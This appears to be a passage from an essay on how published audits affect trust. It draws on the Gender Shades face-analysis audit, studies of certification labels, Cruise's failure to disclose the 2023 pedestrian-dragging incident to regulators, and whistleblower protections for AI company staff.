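The best-known case is Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses from a photograph whether somebody is a man or a woman. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. They used photographs of members of parliament, of whom 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. The products made very few mistakes with lighter-skinned men and many with darker-skinned women. The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

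*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports the results of repeating the test in August 2018 with two more companies, Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
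| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 or less |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 or less |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's 22.5%.

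This doesn't prove that naming companies works, though it looks like strong evidence. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name. They added Kairos partly because it had publicly discussed Gender Shades, so it knew about the problem too. IBM released its new version only 66 days after receiving the results, so some of the work was quite possibly already under way.

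Other details make it more likely that the audit had an effect. In 2018, error rates at Amazon and Kairos were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier, which suggests that not all products in this market were improving anyway. Microsoft described changing its training data and tests to make its product work equally well for different groups. The researchers had not given the photographs to any company, so the companies could not have trained their products on them, though they could have collected similar ones.

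The audit probably sped up the repairs, but by an unknown amount. A better way to measure the effect would be to test a few dozen companies, publish the results for a random half, and test them all again a year later.

Gender Shades also gave companies an unusually clear target. It named several competitors, reported comparable figures for each, and found a fault that better training data could reduce. TÜV SÜD's reviews of Waymo produced no such figures. Publishing an attack success rate for a browser assistant would come closer to setting a clear target, but the follow-up audit would need new attacks as well as the published ones.

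### Whether a label makes people trust a product

In most experiments on public trust, participants see a certification label rather than an audit report. This is realistic, because few passengers would read a report before getting into a taxi.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. Labels increased people's trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, particularly when a mistake could do serious harm. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more than worries about performance. That is a drawback for adversarial testing, which is mostly about how a system works and fails.

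In three later experiments, a simple label also raised trust, but seeing labelled systems made people trust unlabelled ones less. This could be unfair to small companies whose products are just as safe but who can't afford an audit.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found almost no effect. They asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited money and were deciding how much to let an adviser invest. One group had a software adviser with no further information. Another was told that a reliable agency had certified the software, and a third that a mathematical proof showed it would take their preferences into account. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

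A proof of this kind is much stronger evidence than a test, because a tester can try only some inputs, while a proof covers all of them, though only for the property it is about. Yet people trusted the proven software about as much as the software they knew nothing about. Their sense of understanding the adviser varied somewhat with what they had been told. The group with the proven software tended to hand over more money, but the difference was too small to show a clear effect.

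The study could have missed a small effect. If the groups were equal, each had 130 people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual significance level, that difference would have to be about:

2.8 × √(2/130) ≈ 0.35 standard deviations

The 2.8 is the same figure as in the earlier comparison of two software versions. If the label had raised trust by 0.1 standard deviations, the increase would therefore probably have gone undetected. The money was also imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own money.

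Halfway through the study, the researchers told participants that the investment had either succeeded or failed. Learning the outcome changed their trust substantially, while the certificate and the proof had hardly affected it. If passengers react the same way, one video of a taxi driving into roadworks or a year of uneventful rides will affect their trust more than any certificate.

The results may conflict because a label helps only when people start out suspicious. Tausch and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that trust has a tipping point, above which a label adds nothing. They also cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used such software called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. People who sincerely say this may still barely react to a certificate.

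It also isn't clear that people care who does the certifying. The people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) were split between labels that companies award themselves and labels from an outside body. Customers have reason to ask who issued a label and who paid for it, given what happened when factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors.

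Surveys on self-driving cars can't isolate the effect of an audit either, because public opinion also responds to crashes, advertising, friends' stories and rides. The American motoring association AAA found that 68% of drivers were afraid of riding in a self-driving car in early 2023, 66% in early 2024 and 61% in early 2025, when only 13% said they would trust one. Cruise's accident and the scandal that followed came between the first two surveys, but the share who were afraid barely changed.

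### More trust is not always better

Trust is useful only if it matches how well the product works. Suppose people rate their trust in a good product at 70 out of 100 and in a bad one at 50, and a label raises both ratings by 10. Trust has gone up, but people are no better at telling the products apart, and more of them will use the bad one. A good audit report would raise trust in the good product and lower trust in the bad one.

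Experiments on labels usually can't detect this, because they compare the same product with and without a label. A better experiment would include products with known faults and test whether the published findings lead people to avoid them. Researchers could also ask participants about specific situations. A sensible passenger might trust a Waymo on a city street, where its published crash record is good, but avoid one on a freeway with roadworks.

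Publishing faults may hurt companies less than they fear. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that people accept a technology more readily when they understand its limitations, and that robotaxi companies could earn more trust by being open about the staff who help the cars remotely. This is an expert's opinion, not an experimental result, and it fits poorly with Tausch and colleagues' finding that bad news damages trust. However, people may react differently when a company admits a limitation beforehand than when it reports a failure afterwards.

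Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, are more suspicious of published testing. They argue that red teaming and announcements about it make companies' safety claims acceptable to the public and regulators, although the tests can't guarantee that the claims are true. One of their reasons is that the number of routes through even a simple program grows exponentially with the number of decisions in it. A program with 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row has over a billion possible routes, and a language model accepts far more varied input. Testers therefore have to generalise from a small sample, which requires assumptions about where the remaining faults are.

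Critics are right that testing can't provide a guarantee, but neither can crash tests or drug trials, and people still learn a lot from those. An outsider can work out roughly how much a published result proves if it includes the number of attempts, the number of failures and the version tested. Tests can also change what a company does, as they did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The criticism fits best when a company announces that it did red teaming but leaves out the numbers, the faults and what it did about them.

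### Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business, published an unusually detailed account of its own failings only after a regulator accused it of not disclosing the worst part of an accident.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then moved forward and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). According to Cruise, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error also kept it from detecting that it was already in the outermost lane.

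The next day, Cruise staff met city, state and NHTSA officials and told them about the Nissan but did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Cruise also kept giving journalists an incomplete account after its managers knew what had happened.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The next day, the company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission on 25 January 2024 and released it to the public (Cruise, 2024).

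#### What the law firm found, and what it left out

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Senior managers had focused on correcting early news stories that wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. Nobody was in charge of making sure officials got the whole story. Cruise's lawyers left a paralegal to do most of the work on the company's crash reports to NHTSA, and neither the one-day nor the ten-day report mentioned the dragging.

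The firm did not find that anyone had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the day of their meeting, which is some evidence that it was not trying to hide what the video showed. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

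The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though they don't directly contradict each other. The criminal charge concerned a written report, while much of the law firm's reasoning about intent concerned the meetings. Cruise also made its admission as part of a deal to avoid prosecution, so no court tested it. Still, the law firm's report, which Cruise paid for, gave a kinder view of the company's motives than the one Cruise later accepted.

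Quinn Emanuel also did not interview any regulators, so its account of the meetings relies mainly on staff memories and documents. It did not assess whether the cars were safe. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to examine the accident, but released Exponent's report with parts blacked out. Exponent did not review the company's overall safety systems. SFist (2024) reports that state regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation.

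An administrative law judge had already ordered Cruise to attach the report to a settlement motion due by 30 January, so publication was not entirely the company's idea. Cruise released the report a few days before the deadline. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, writes that GM hoped the admission would help get the cars back on the road.

#### The penalties and GM's withdrawal

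| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | The false record |

The state fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 a day, according to Claims Journal (2024). NHTSA also required Cruise to explain how it would improve its reporting, describe software updates likely to affect the driving, and meet with the agency every quarter. Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist.

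Losing the permit was far more serious than the three penalties, which come to about $2.1 million. *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (Reuters, 2024) reports that GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, so the penalties amount to about 0.02% of its investment.

GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, according to AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024). It did not blame a loss of trust. The accident may have contributed by delaying the expansion for a year, but Cruise was losing money anyway, and nobody can say whether GM would have kept funding it without the scandal.

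#### What publication could still repair

Publishing the law firm's report in January 2024 could do little for passengers' trust in Cruise. The company had already suspended its service, and the report did not address whether the next car would stop, which passengers would most want to know. Admitting a failure that regulators have already exposed also gives little indication of whether a company will disclose the next one voluntarily.

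The report probably did more good with the authorities. Prosecutors listed the internal investigation and the decision to publish its findings among their reasons for settling the case. That gives other companies a practical reason to publish, even if the public pays no attention.

Competitors could learn from it as well. Any robotaxi company can now test whether its cars detect a person trapped underneath and stay stopped. Competitors can benefit even if nobody trusts Cruise or it is no longer in business, but they need technical detail, and Cruise had blacked out some of that.

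A single sentence to officials on 3 October would have cost the company much less than the investigation did. It might not have saved the permit, because the accident itself was alarming, but it would have given regulators one less reason to doubt everything else the company told them.

### What staff learn from a published audit

There is much less evidence on how audits affect employees than on how they affect customers. The experiments on labels studied users, and the Gender Shades follow-up measured products. Neither shows whether an engineer who sees an honest audit becomes more likely to report the next fault.

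Unlike the public, staff can compare the published report with what they saw at work. If a company announces that it passed an audit but leaves out a problem everyone in the office knows about, customers may trust it more while staff trust it less. A report that includes the embarrassing findings should be more likely to convince staff, at least if the company then acts on them.

At Cruise, staff reported the dragging internally, but the news did not reach two executives who briefed officials. A contractor at the scene took over 100 photographs and videos, some showing a trail of blood behind the car, and these were in the company's database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in the company's chat channel that the car had dragged the woman. More than 100 employees knew before the meetings with officials, yet the chief legal officer and the head of global government affairs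 went into their briefings unaware of it. More reports to the same database and chat channel would not have helped unless someone had passed them on to those executives.

The company also waited more than a week to interview the contractors who monitored the cars remotely, although they had seen or heard signs that the car kept moving. Quinn Emanuel learned about two of them only after Cruise announced mass layoffs in December. One then declined to be interviewed and the other didn't reply. To investigate honestly, a company should finish interviewing witnesses before it dismisses them.

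Publication could have affected the remaining staff at Cruise in two ways. Many senior managers left, including the chief executive, which may have shown employees that leaders also face consequences. But the report named individual staff and quoted their private messages, including one saying that the company's "leaders have failed us". Some people would conclude that it is safer not to put a worry in writing. Nobody seems to have surveyed employees before and after publication, so there is no way to tell which reaction was more common.

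Quinn Emanuel recommended better training, a small team for dealing with regulators, and having a lawyer and either a senior engineer or the safety chief approve crash reports. These changes would probably have helped in October 2023. The recommendations did not include an anonymous way to raise concerns, which would matter more if managers already knew about the next problem and preferred to ignore it.

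#### Protection for people who speak up

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

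The letter shows that some employees thought the existing channels were inadequate, but with 13 signatures, several of them anonymous, it can't show how common that view was. Former employees also had less to lose by signing, although some may have worried about confidentiality agreements.

California responded to part of this in 2025 with a law known as SB 53. It protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers from the most advanced AI models. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The updates are a good idea because someone who hears nothing after reporting a fault may reasonably conclude that reporting is pointless.

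The law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A tester's concern that a fix for prompt injection doesn't work would probably fall well short of that, even if thousands of users could lose private documents. For most routine findings, testers therefore still depend on the company's own rules and on how managers treat people who bring bad news. OpenAI's dispute with two of the employees it dismissed in October 2026, over what they had told outside evaluators, shows how uncertain those rules can be.

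#### How a company could find out

The number of reports staff file is not enough to measure their trust. If they file 40 reports in the year before an audit and 60 in the year after, they may have become more willing to speak up, or the product may have got worse. A fall could likewise mean that staff have become less willing to speak up or that the product has improved.

A better measure is the share of serious faults that staff had reported before somebody else found them. Suppose customers, outside testers and monitoring find 50 serious faults each year. If staff had already reported 10 of them in the first year and 25 in the second, the share has risen from 20% to 50%. That would be decent evidence that staff are reporting more of what they know, provided the faults in both years were about equally easy for them to notice.

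The company would still have to show that publication caused any change in reporting. If it has several product teams, it could publish and act on findings for some of them a few months before the others, then compare how reporting changes in the two groups. It could also use an anonymous survey to ask staff whether they had seen a problem they didn't report, and why. The survey would also reach testers like those Ren and colleagues interviewed, whose managers had made it clear that some findings were unwelcome.
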